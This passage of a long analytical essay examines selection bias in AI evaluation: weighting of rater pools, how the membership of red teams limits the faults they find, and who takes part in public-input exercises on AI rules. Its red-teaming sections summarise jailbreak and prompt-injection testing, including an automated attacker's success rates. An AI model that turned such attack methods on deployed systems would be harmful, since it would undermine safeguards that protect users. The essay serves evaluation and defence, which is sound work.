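Even a correlation as small as 0.0005 means that people who prefer X are about 17% more likely to join than people who don't. A random sample from the same population would typically have a correlation of about 0.00006. The correlation is hard to interpret without the population size. If the same 17% difference applied in a city of one million, the correlation would be about 0.008, and the 10,000 raters would again be as informative as 160 random people.

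Weights can reduce the correlation in the formula, but they also replace $n$ with the smaller effective sample size from Kish's formula. Weighting improves accuracy only if the gain from the lower correlation exceeds the loss from the smaller effective sample.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues applied the identity to three surveys on COVID-19 vaccination in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). One survey, of Facebook users, had about 250,000 responses a week and was weighted mainly by age and gender. In April 2021 its estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people, and by May it overstated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 points. A poll by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 people per round, was off by at most about 4 points.

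The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, is the closest parallel to the example with the referred B members. In one round, people without any college education were 14% of respondents but 39% of the population. Weighting corrected this imbalance exactly, and the survey also weighted by race, age and sex. Yet by May its estimate of the vaccination rate was still 14 points too high. Among people of the same education, race, age and sex, those who were vaccinated were evidently more likely to respond.

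Better recruitment seems to explain more of the small poll's success than better weights do. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the poll using only age and gender, its estimate of vaccination was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey was off by 11 points at the time.

The researchers could calculate the correlation only because the government published a count of vaccinated people. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) notes that nobody can estimate it from the sample alone, because the sample contains no one who stayed out. There is no official count of preferences between chatbot answers, so a developer can't use the identity to calculate the size of the error. The identity is more useful for showing how little selection it takes to cancel the benefit of a large pool.

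### Setting limits on the remaining error

A sensitivity analysis estimates how far the result would move if the weighting condition failed by a stated amount. In the example with the referred B members, the weighted figure was 62.5%. Suppose the developer thinks A members in the pool could differ from those outside by up to 5 points in either direction, and B members by up to 15. Each group is half of the population, so the total error could be as large as 10 points, and the true figure lies between 52.5% and 72.5%. The true figure in the example, 55%, is within this range.

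The developer can also calculate how much people outside the pool would have to differ from those inside to change the decision. Assuming the A members are typical, the claim that most people prefer X fails if support for X is at least 25 points lower among B members outside the pool than among those inside. Readers can then judge whether a gap that large is plausible.

The limits should be based on evidence where possible, such as the gap between referred raters and those who applied on their own. Another source is a question whose answer is already known for the target population, such as how often people use AI. If the weighted pool is off by ten points on that question, some hidden trait is affecting who joins. A close match proves less, since the pool could still judge tact differently from the population.

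Kawano and colleagues used Pew's survey results to set three levels of bias: favourable (3.0 points), typical (6.1) and extreme (19.0). If a survey finds that 60% of people prefer X, subtracting the favourable or typical bias still leaves a majority, but subtracting the extreme one does not. These figures come from American surveys on matters of fact, so they are only a rough starting point for preferences.

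Kawano and colleagues used these levels in a simulation with census records from California. They drew biased samples of about 74,000 people, selected mostly by income, and then adjusted them by age, race and sex. With extreme bias, the 95% intervals from most methods almost never contained the true value. Two methods did better. One gave the biased sample less influence when its results differed from those of a random sample. The other used a random sample of people who had answered the same question, so that the selection model could include the answer itself. The second method gave the most accurate estimates at every level of bias.

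A developer could copy the second approach by having a random sample of the public judge some of the same answers. But the simulation's random sample had about 7,300 people, which is more than most rater pools have. A few hundred people would give a much noisier correction, though they might still reveal a gap of 10 or 15 points.

An estimate needs wider limits when the pool is missing a whole group. If that group makes up 10% of the population and 60% of everyone else prefers X, the share of the whole population that prefers X could be anywhere from 54% to 64%. Narrowing that range requires either an assumption about the missing group or ratings from some of its members.

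Dependence between raters is a separate problem, and weights can make it worse. In the first example, the weighted pool was as precise as 640 independent raters. If the 200 B members came from four circles of 50 friends, with a correlation of 0.1 between friends' judgements, it would be only as precise as about 135, because four circles would determine half of the result. The analyst can include this dependence in the error bars by resampling whole referral trees and recalculating the weights each time.

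| Problem in the pool | What weighting does | How to bound the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of a recorded group whose members are typical of it | Removes the bias but lowers precision | Report the effective sample size |
| A hidden trait that partly follows recorded ones | Removes some of the bias | Try several sets of weighting traits, then allow for a further gap within cells |
| Recruits who are unlike others in their cell | Leaves the bias and may increase it | Multiply the largest plausible gap by the cell's population share |
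| A cell with nobody in it | Nothing, unless a model guesses | Suppose that everyone in the cell prefers X, then that nobody does |
| Raters who came through a few referral trees | Nothing, and may increase the random error | Redraw whole trees and recalculate the weights |
| Careless or dishonest answers | Multiplies them in scarce groups | Give the result with and without the suspect raters |

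## Judging the coverage of a red team

A red team mainly produces a list of faults. Weighting changes how much each answer counts, so it can't add a fault that nobody found. Nor do the listed faults need weights, because a serious fault is worth fixing whether one person found it or fifty did. Judging a red team therefore means asking what its members never looked for.

This makes coverage more important than proportion. Suppose a population has 50 different backgrounds, each shared by 2% of people, and each background lets people notice one fault that nobody else would. A random sample of 100 people will contain an average of two from each background, but it will miss about seven backgrounds. A team of 50, with one person from each background, would notice every fault.

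A red team may find few faults because the model is safe or because the team was narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't show that the risks are low, and that the team's composition and instructions can affect which risks it covers.

### The chance of missing a fault

If a share $s$ of the people a developer might recruit would notice a certain fault, the chance that $n$ independently chosen people all miss it is

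$$(1-s)^n$$

If 2% of recruits have the right background, a red team of 100 people has a 13% chance of including none of them. If recruitment favours other people and cuts the share to 0.2%, that chance rises to 82%. To bring it down to 5%, the developer would need about 150 people in the first case and 1,500 in the second. Adding one person with the right background would be far cheaper.

Referrals can do the same damage without changing the average share. Suppose the 100 people join as ten circles of ten friends, and everyone in a circle has the same background. The team then gets only ten chances to include the background it needs, so the probability of missing it is again 82%. Across many such teams, 2% of the members would still have that background.

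A red-teamer with the right background can still miss the fault by spending the session on something else. If only half of the 2% would think to test for it, a random team of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it.

The Financial Times (2023) interviewed members of the red team for OpenAI's GPT-4. One of them, the technology and human rights researcher Roya Pakzad, had tested the model in English and Farsi for gender, racial and religious bias, including bias about head coverings. A team with no Farsi speaker could not have run some of these tests, and might not have thought of them.

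### Estimating what two teams missed

Developers can estimate the number of unseen faults in the way that ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. With red teams, two groups test the same model separately and compare their lists. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ faults and have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

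$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 60 faults, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, the total is 100. Together the teams found 80, so about 20 remain.

This calculation assumes that the teams work independently. If there are 150 faults, independent teams of this strength would both find about 20 of them. But members who know each other may exchange tips, and people from the same professional circle tend to try the same things. If this raises the overlap to 30, the estimate is still 100, so the developer expects 20 undiscovered faults when at least 70 remain.

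The estimate can also be too low when the teams have no contact, because some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 50 obvious faults and 150 obscure ones, and each team finds 80% of the obvious faults and 10% of the obscure ones. Each team then finds 55 faults, about 33 of which the other team also finds. This gives an estimate of about 90 faults, less than half the true total of 200. The estimate also leaves out any faults that neither team could have noticed.

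Other errors inflate the estimate. If one team concentrates on medicine and the other on computer code, few of their findings will overlap and the estimate will be far too high. The same happens if the teams describe one fault in different words and the analyst counts it twice. But if the teams had the same brief and the analyst matched their findings carefully, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

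A developer with a single team can use a related method from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If 40 of the team's 200 reports describe a fault that appears in no other report, the next report has roughly a 20% chance of describing something new. This estimate assumes that the next report comes from the same sort of person. A figure near zero would show that this team had run out of new findings, but a newcomer from elsewhere might still produce many. An auditor could check by recruiting a few people through an unrelated route and counting how many of their findings are new.

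### What developers have disclosed

According to its 2023 *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team the model in August 2022 and worked with more than 50, in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, law and education. It chose them for their research or experience, which favoured people with higher education or a career in industry, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI acknowledged that this had probably affected how they tested the model's politics and values, and that it favoured risks already familiar to academics and AI firms. It described the exercise as "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

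OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. This is evidence of wider reach, but some of the languages may have had only one speaker in the group, and the red-teamers may not have tested the model in every language they spoke.

Later that year, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, made choosing the team's composition the first step in planning an exercise. They suggest that the best mix of professions, ages, locations and languages depends on the model. They list six limitations of red-teaming, including its cost, possible harm to participants and results that go out of date, but they omit recruitment bias, which OpenAI had described the year before. They also say that OpenAI's staff generally make the first decisions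 about which areas to test. Outside experts can add areas, but even a varied team may begin with a narrow list.

System cards in 2026 describe both human and automated testing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports that expert humans and external testers used diverse approaches, and that the company spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards on almost any topic. Its card for GPT-6 Astra mentions "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" as well as automated attacks. Anthropic's card covering its Mythos 5 model reports internal and external red-teaming of the safeguards against cyberattacks. These statements describe effort and method, but to judge coverage, readers also need to know who the testers were, how the developer found them and what they left untested. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024)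 recommends that reports name the significant risk areas that the team knowingly did not examine, and says this information is fairly safe to publish.

A public call for applicants does not guarantee a varied team. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a new safeguard, most of whom had applied through a page on its website. Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's AI models, scored the applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the company admitted the highest scorers. This makes sense for testing whether skilled attackers can break one safeguard, but it would be a poor way to find out which harms the safeguard should cover, because someone with unusual knowledge and no experience of attacking AI models might score badly.

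Interviews with red-teamers are limited evidence of who does this work, because researchers often find interviewees through the same kinds of contacts that bring people into red-teaming. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, recruiting first through social and professional networks and then through the participants themselves. Only two of the 17 were women. That may well reflect the industry, but we can't estimate the share of red-teamers who are women from a sample recruited this way.

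For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues avoided referrals by inviting people who had made or used public red-teaming datasets, starting with the most prominent. All 22 participants had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through possible prompts, and several named coverage as a goal. They meant coverage of the things a person could type, so a dataset could do well on that measure and still omit every harm that matters to a particular community.

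### Telling people where to look

Developers can improve coverage by assigning red-teamers to specific areas. In *STAR*, a Google study by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a language model. The instructions for each conversation specified a rule to make the model break, a kind of use to imitate and how aggressive to be, while the red-teamer chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a target group, defined by gender, race or both.

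This produced a fairly even spread across most of the groups. The exceptions were non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. The plan included these groups, but the researchers could not recruit enough of their members, and only members of a group were supposed to judge the conversations about it.

Weidinger and colleagues then compared samples of their own conversations, Anthropic's 2022 attacks, attacks from a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON, and ordinary conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They sorted all of these into 20 topics by similarity. The table shows what share of each sample fell into each of four topics.

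| Topic | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gender and race bias | 2% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 1% | 1% |

STAR's three largest topics made up 56% of its sample, compared with 52% for Anthropic and 43% for DEF CON, so its conversations were no more varied than the others. Its instructions concentrated the conversations on the topics the researchers wanted covered.

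The first row is more worrying, since all three red teams almost ignored the topic that users flagged most. Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Users may flag an answer for being useless as well as for being harmful, and STAR's red-teamers could not upload files, which may explain some of the gap in the second row. A red team also shouldn't just copy the first column, because a criminal who gets useful help from a chatbot has no reason to flag the conversation. Still, user reports are one of the few independent checks on coverage, and a developer should be able to explain why its tests leave out a topic that users often report.

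The study also tested whether members of a group are better at finding faults that affect it. Members and outsiders each made half of the attacks aimed at a group, and their success rates did not differ significantly. When judging the finished conversations, members were more likely to notice a violation, though the size of the gap is unclear. Members saw a violation in 45% of cases. The figure for outsiders is 30% in the text and 39% in the table, but the table's separate figures for hate speech and stereotypes are both 41%. The difference was clearest for hate speech, where members saw a violation in 50% of cases.

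Attackers' backgrounds may still matter. STAR told its attackers which group to target and which rule to break, so outsiders never had to think of the problem themselves. The finding suggests that a developer who already knows about a possible harm can ask almost anyone to test for it, provided the right people judge the results. It offers little evidence about how a developer learns of the harm in the first place.

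A red team's instructions can also narrow its search. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions in 45 ways and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than moderately specific ones, while including a definition of the harm led to fewer. The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they revealed, and human red-teamers might respond differently to the instructions. But it shows that two teams with the same members could produce different results because of their instructions, so an auditor should read those instructions before blaming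 recruitment for a gap in coverage.

### Public and multilingual exercises

Open enrolment can also reach people whom a company's contacts would miss. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with the US standards agency NIST in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers.

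Enrolment was open, but the organizers had already chosen the three scenarios. Participants also had to hear about the event and have time for it, and the organizers specifically invited people such as AI researchers, security professionals and lawyers. The exercise could show what a broad group does with a set task, but it offered little chance to discover harms unrelated to food, travel or films.

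The organizers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise at a cybersecurity conference. Kennedy and colleagues say that this team came from a broad spectrum of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines, but they give no breakdown. Choosing by score can easily undo the benefit of open enrolment. If nine of the 457 people (about 2%) shared a rare background, the chance that none of them made the top 30 would be 54%, even if background had no effect on scores.

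Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence used a different design in late 2024. Their challenge tested AI models for cultural bias across nine countries and their languages, with some participants in person and others online. Kennedy and colleagues report that the results were useful for building new tests. This approach can find faults that open enrolment in one country would miss, because some faults may appear only in certain languages.

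A red team that works only in English can miss failures that appear in other languages. In a small experiment reported in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) machine-translated 75 harmful requests from a standard English test into five languages and sent the originals and translations to a small Meta model from 2024. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but gave 35 across 375 attempts in the other languages, with at least five in each. An AI classifier judged the answers and no native speakers checked them, so the exact rates are doubtful. The 375 attempts also repeat the same 75 requests, so they are weaker evidence than 375 separate ones.

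Translation also preserves the original list of harms. It can reveal that a safeguard fails in Yoruba, but will miss an insult or a political rumour that exists only in Yoruba. To find those, the developer needs people who know both the language and the place.

### Testing by the people a fault would hurt

Some harms are hard for outsiders to see. In South Korea, people look down on graduates of regional universities, and many regard this as a fair judgement of merit. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to test chatbots for this prejudice. The researchers advertised on two online communities, one for professionals and one for students, and 117 people expressed interest.

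In 45-minute sessions, the participants made 82 attempts to draw out prejudice and judged 52 of them successful. Many drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. A developer would be unlikely to put that on a list of harms. However, the study had no outsiders for comparison and the participants judged their own results, so it doesn't show how many of the 52 an ordinary red team would have missed.

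The participants' distress rose by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. They also came away believing that others viewed their group less favorably, though their personal self-esteem did not measurably change. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as shame, a pounding heart or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the distress came from the prejudice and how much from 45 minutes of demanding work.

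The work also had benefits. Fourteen participants wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting others like themselves. The researchers had taken unusual care. They warned applicants about the content, had staff with counselling training watch for distress, offered a guided meditation and paid people in full even if they stopped early. A company that asks for the same work without this support could expect worse results.

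Protecting participants can reduce coverage. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma and gave them information about counselling. That was surely right, but the people a prejudice has hurt most may know forms of it that others don't. Researchers could learn some of what they know by interviewing them about their experiences, without exposing them to a chatbot's insults, and somebody else could then run the tests.

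### Experts and automated attackers

Small expert teams can be a good choice when the developer knows what to look for. If a specialist has a 50% chance of finding a certain fault and a lay person has a 1% chance, it takes 69 lay people to match one specialist's chance. Lay people couldn't recognize some faults, such as a subtly dangerous laboratory procedure, so no number of them would be enough. Small teams also make it easier to keep dangerous findings secret. Ahmad and colleagues expect the need for expertise to grow as models improve.

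Experts are at a disadvantage in finding faults outside their field. Adding more of them doesn't help if none could notice the fault, and specialists who recommend one another are likely to have many of the same gaps in knowledge. A developer that relies on experts should therefore claim coverage only of the areas they tested.

Automated red-teaming can now outperform people on well-defined tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model that the company trained to find weaknesses in its other models, mainly vulnerability to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent will read). In one test, GPT-Red and human red-teamers attacked GPT-5.1 in the same predefined scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, and the people succeeded in 13%. An early version also discovered a new class of attack, so automated systems can find methods that people have missed.

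But the people who wrote the scenarios had already decided what would count as a failure. The test shows that GPT-Red is much better at reaching a given goal, but neither side had to work out which goals mattered. OpenAI also reports that only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeds against a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company used GPT-Red's attacks to train that model, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would resist attackers who think differently. OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party red-teamers.

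Gaikwad argues that an automated attacker can search a list of harms more thoroughly than people can, but cannot detect that the list is incomplete. This is right for systems that receive a fixed goal but probably too strong as a general rule. A developer could ask a language model to propose harms missing from the list, and such models can draw on text about a great many places. The suggestions would still depend on what people had written, so they might omit a harm that a community seldom discusses online.

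Gaikwad says it would count against the argument if an automated attacker with an English-centred list of harms found local harms as often as local residents do. A developer could make this comparison fairer by giving both sides an open brief, removing the harms already on its own list, and having members of the affected communities judge which of the remaining ones are real. Human red-teamers would add little coverage if the automated attacker found nearly everything they did, but the developer would need both if their findings barely overlapped.

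## Judging a public-input exercise

In public-input exercises, some participants write rules for AI models and vote on them, while others rank answers or discuss a policy in small groups. Organizers usually present the result as what people in general want, so knowing who took part is much more important than it is for a red team, which can succeed because of one unusual member.

A reader can check a public-input exercise by finding out who could have been invited, who was invited, who answered, who failed a screening test, and who quit or had their answers removed. An organizer needs more evidence to say that the public had a part in the decision than to say what the public thinks.

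### The exercises and their organizers' wording

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues turned the results into a constitution, a list of written principles, and trained a model on it (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank answers to sensitive prompts, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

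The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, which asks about 1,000 people questions about AI every two months. Prolific says in a case study that the participants come from its platform. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarizes seven rounds with more than 6,000 people.

In Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's method, Deliberative Polling, participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. In November 2025 the lab and Meta held a forum on AI glasses (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes another forum held that month, on AI agents, with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies.

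Anthropic has run two much larger studies. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. For the first Anthropic Public Record, a survey the company plans to repeat (Anthropic, 2026), the polling firm YouGov questioned Americans from its online panel.

| Exercise | Route to participants | People | Organizer's wording |
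|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | PureSpectrum, a survey company | 1,002 | "representative sample" |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Not named in the announcement | About 1,000 | "a wide spread of perspectives" |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Prolific | About 1,000 a round | "a representative sample of the globe" |
| Forum on AI glasses, 2025 | General-population sample | 319 | "representative samples of the general population" |
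| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | Samples in the US and India | 503 | "nationally representative samples" |
| Claude interviews, 2025 | Every Claude.ai account holder | 80,508 | "Claude users around the world" |
| Anthropic Public Record, 2025 | YouGov's online panel | 51,993 | "nationally representative" |

Descriptions of the sample can vary even within one exercise. Huang and colleagues describe theirs as representative "across age, gender, income, and geography". They could not include race because PureSpectrum's tools didn't track it. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) calls the sample "roughly representative", while the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls it "a representative group of 1,000 Americans". The best statement to quote comes near the end of Huang and colleagues'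 paper, where they write that they don't want to claim that the input represents the will of the US public as a whole.

### Who drops out along the way

Even when a survey selects people at random, most of them don't take part. For a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports a response rate of 87% among the panel members it sampled. Counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left, the rate was 3%. A rate that low makes large bias possible but doesn't prove it. Nobody can calculate an equivalent rate for a panel that people sign up to themselves.

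Collective Constitutional AI then screened people for familiarity with AI. Participants had to have discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The organizers added this screen because pilots without it had attracted spam and confused, off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product have not both read about it and discussed it. The exercise is better evidence about Americans who were already following AI than about Americans in general.

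Organizers can also get usable answers by briefing participants instead of screening them. In the forum on AI glasses, 57.9% of participants spent no time using AI for work or school on a typical day. The organizers gave everyone briefing materials, videos and a chance to question experts. This costs more than a two-question screen, but it allows people who know little about AI to stay in the sample.

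OpenAI required participants to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. In Japan or Chile, two of the countries included, the English requirement could easily favour people who have more education or work in more international jobs. OpenAI acknowledges that this and other criteria introduced selection bias.

People can also have unequal influence after they join. OpenAI's participants each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. If half had reviewed 5 and half 20, the second half would have supplied 80% of the rankings. In Collective Constitutional AI, the published opinion groups contain 1,094 people, 92 more than the final sample, apparently because the organizers formed the groups before removing invalid participants. Readers would want to know how those 92 people voted.

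For the Claude interviews, Anthropic removed people who didn't answer the question about their concerns. There were 112,846 responses before filtering, according to Particle News, a news summary. If that is correct, 29% of them are missing from the analysis. The people who stopped early may have been less worried about AI, less interested in it or short of time, so it is hard to guess in which direction removing them skewed the results.

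### Separating three selection effects

People who join survey panels differ from people who don't. Prolific's members, for instance, tend to have more education and more experience with AI. Readers couldn't see either difference in a table of ages and sexes. They could see the education difference if the organizer also printed the sample's education levels beside the population's.

Global Dialogues reports that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly. If a quarter of the world's people are offline, about nine in ten of the rest would have to do so for that figure to hold worldwide. It seems much more likely that the sample contains too many heavy users of AI. The rounds also average only about 14 people per country, too few to draw conclusions about most countries separately.

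Interest in AI can skew a sample in a second way, because people who care about a topic are more likely to respond. The Claude interviews are the extreme case, since everyone in them used Claude and agreed to talk to it about AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) lists among its caveats that the study covers only people with personal accounts "who chose to respond". As with the large vaccination surveys, the number of interviews doesn't correct this skew.

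The Public Record gives some idea of how much this skew matters, because it covered people who don't use AI as well as people who do. Among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses from AI, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. The figure for everyone was 64%, so a sample made up only of daily users at work would have been 10 points too low. Support for government involvement in AI was 74% among people who used AI daily both at work and at home and 71% overall, so a sample of only those users would have been just 3 points too high.

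In the two Anthropic studies, 22% of the Claude users raised jobs or the economy as a concern, compared with 64% in the Public Record. This gap is weak evidence of selection, because the Claude users answered an interviewer's open question while the survey offered a list of 20 harms, and people mention far fewer worries unprompted.

A table of participants' AI use can show this effect if a good random sample has answered the same question, but tables of age, sex and education can't. The forum on AI glasses published a table of AI use. A large share of its participants didn't use AI at work or school, so the table doesn't suggest that enthusiasts dominated. The forum also had a control group, which answered the surveys without deliberating. Comparing the two groups' first answers could show whether people willing to spend hours discussing AI differ from people willing only to fill in a form,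 but not how either group differs from people who refused both.

The third effect comes from partner organizations that recruit through their own networks. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the organizers considered recruiting this way, by contacting people they knew or starting a snowball sample from groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. They used a survey company instead, which was the right choice for a claim about the public. A sample from those groups could have matched the census on race and sex while consisting almost entirely of people who work on AI. Demographic tables would show the problem only if they included occupation. It would be simpler to publish how many participants each partner recruited.

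### When participants set one another's agenda

Collective Constitutional AI ran on Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding a statement. The first participants could vote only on the organizers' 21 seed statements, and later participants voted on a mixture of those and statements that earlier participants had added. By the end there were 1,127 submissions, which the Collective Intelligence Project cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and statements it judged irrelevant or unworkable.

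Late statements had less chance to gather votes. Participants cast about 38 votes each, if the published total of 38,252 is for the final sample. If Polis had shown all 275 statements equally often, a statement added when only 100 participants were left to vote would have received about 14 votes. About five of these would have come from the smaller of the two opinion groups Polis identified, so one disagreement could have moved that group's result by 20 percentage points. Polis doesn't show statements equally often and may have given new ones more exposure, but it could not show them to people who had already left.

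Those few votes mattered because of how the organizers chose the winners. They multiplied the share of each opinion group that agreed with a statement:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree}\mid\text{group A})\times P(\text{agree}\mid\text{group B})$$

They ranked the statements by this score and kept the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off.

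This rule protects the smaller group, which could block a statement with only about 35% of the participants, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The score also stays the same if a recruiter brings in too many members of group A, as long as they are typical of the group. But the rule does not protect people who were never admitted. If Americans who avoid AI would have formed a third group with different priorities, the screen removed them before the software could identify that group.

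Huang and colleagues argue that the seeds probably made no material difference, because participants added so many other statements and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. They didn't test this, and the final text gives some reason for doubt. At least seven of the 21 seeds ended up in the public constitution, alone or merged with participants' statements. One of them is a call for respect for "freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", which the organizers had based on Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic nevertheless cites the resulting principle as an example of overlap between the public's constitution and its own. It also quotes two "conflicting public statements" about individual liberty and the common good, both of which the organizers had written.

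The reported overlap of roughly 50% between the two constitutions is partly due to the organizers' seed statements. Much of the participants' constitution might have come out the same without the seeds, since these needed participants' votes to be included and some participants wrote very similar statements themselves.

Early participants bias the agenda only if they differ from later ones. If people arrive in random order, the early ones' influence adds only noise, and another run would produce a somewhat different list. But people keen on AI probably answer first. The organizers have released the data, so anyone could check whether early statements did better than late ones on the same subject. A future exercise could collect all statements before voting starts, or run two separate sessions and compare the lists, as an auditor compares referral chains that started with different people.

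This matters most when the exercise produces a list of priorities or rules, because an idea that nobody raised in time can't be chosen. It matters much less when each participant answers fixed questions alone, but then the organizer sets the whole agenda. OpenAI chose the prompts that its participants saw, and Anthropic wrote the 17 hopes from which the Public Record's respondents picked three.

Interaction also makes participants' answers less independent. If the 319 people in the forum on AI glasses had talked in groups of ten, and the discussion left a correlation of 0.05 between the answers of people in the same group, their final answers would carry about as much information as 220 independent ones. In Global Dialogues, participants respond to one another's statements, and Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, quotes some of these statements with the number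 of people who agreed, such as 49 or 34. Without the number who saw each statement, a reader can't tell whether 49 is most of them or very few.

### How well the organizers' defence holds up

Organizers can fairly reply that a sample filled by quotas is better than no consultation. An article in Lawfare argues that the preferences of "a handful of employees" still shape how leading developers design their systems, and 1,002 members of the public are clearly a more varied group. New ideas can also be useful even if the people who suggest them are not a cross-section of the country. About half of the ideas in the public constitution did not match Anthropic's, including one about accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories tested, and did equally well on language and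 mathematics.

The same tests don't support the stronger claim that the model represents Americans' views. On a set of opinion questions, its answers matched those of every political group 2 to 3 points less closely than the other model's did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants may have wanted that from a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether the sample was representative.

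A second defence, that the exact mix of people can't matter much because many findings hold across groups, works only if the groups compared include those that disagree. The Public Record shows agreement across the usual demographic lines. Job loss was the top fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and in every state. But the gap between people who use AI daily at work and non-users was 16 points, about three times the gap between the parties. YouGov set quotas on age, gender, education and race within each state, and none of these would correct a sample with too many AI users.

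OpenAI's main finding was that participants agreed about 80% of the time with an AI model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI had deliberately included answers that reflected different opinions, so participants weren't ranking four versions of the same view. However, the company notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than what the Spec says.

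The last defence is that the input was only advisory. This is a good answer to the complaint that 1,000 people had no mandate to decide for the rest, but advice about public opinion still has to come from something like a cross-section of the public. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) treats the input as advisory, presenting consultation as a way to understand what people expect. Organizers often claim more than that. In a policy memo, Anthropic says that Collective Constitutional AI increases "representation, accountability, and transparency". In a later post on the Model Spec, OpenAI describes collective alignment as one way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

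OpenAI's process gave the public much less control than that. Its staff and AI models turned the rankings into proposed changes, and internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It did publish this account, including which kinds of proposal it rejected, so outsiders can at least see what happened to the advice. In an advisory process the company also still makes the decision, and in the Public Record only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

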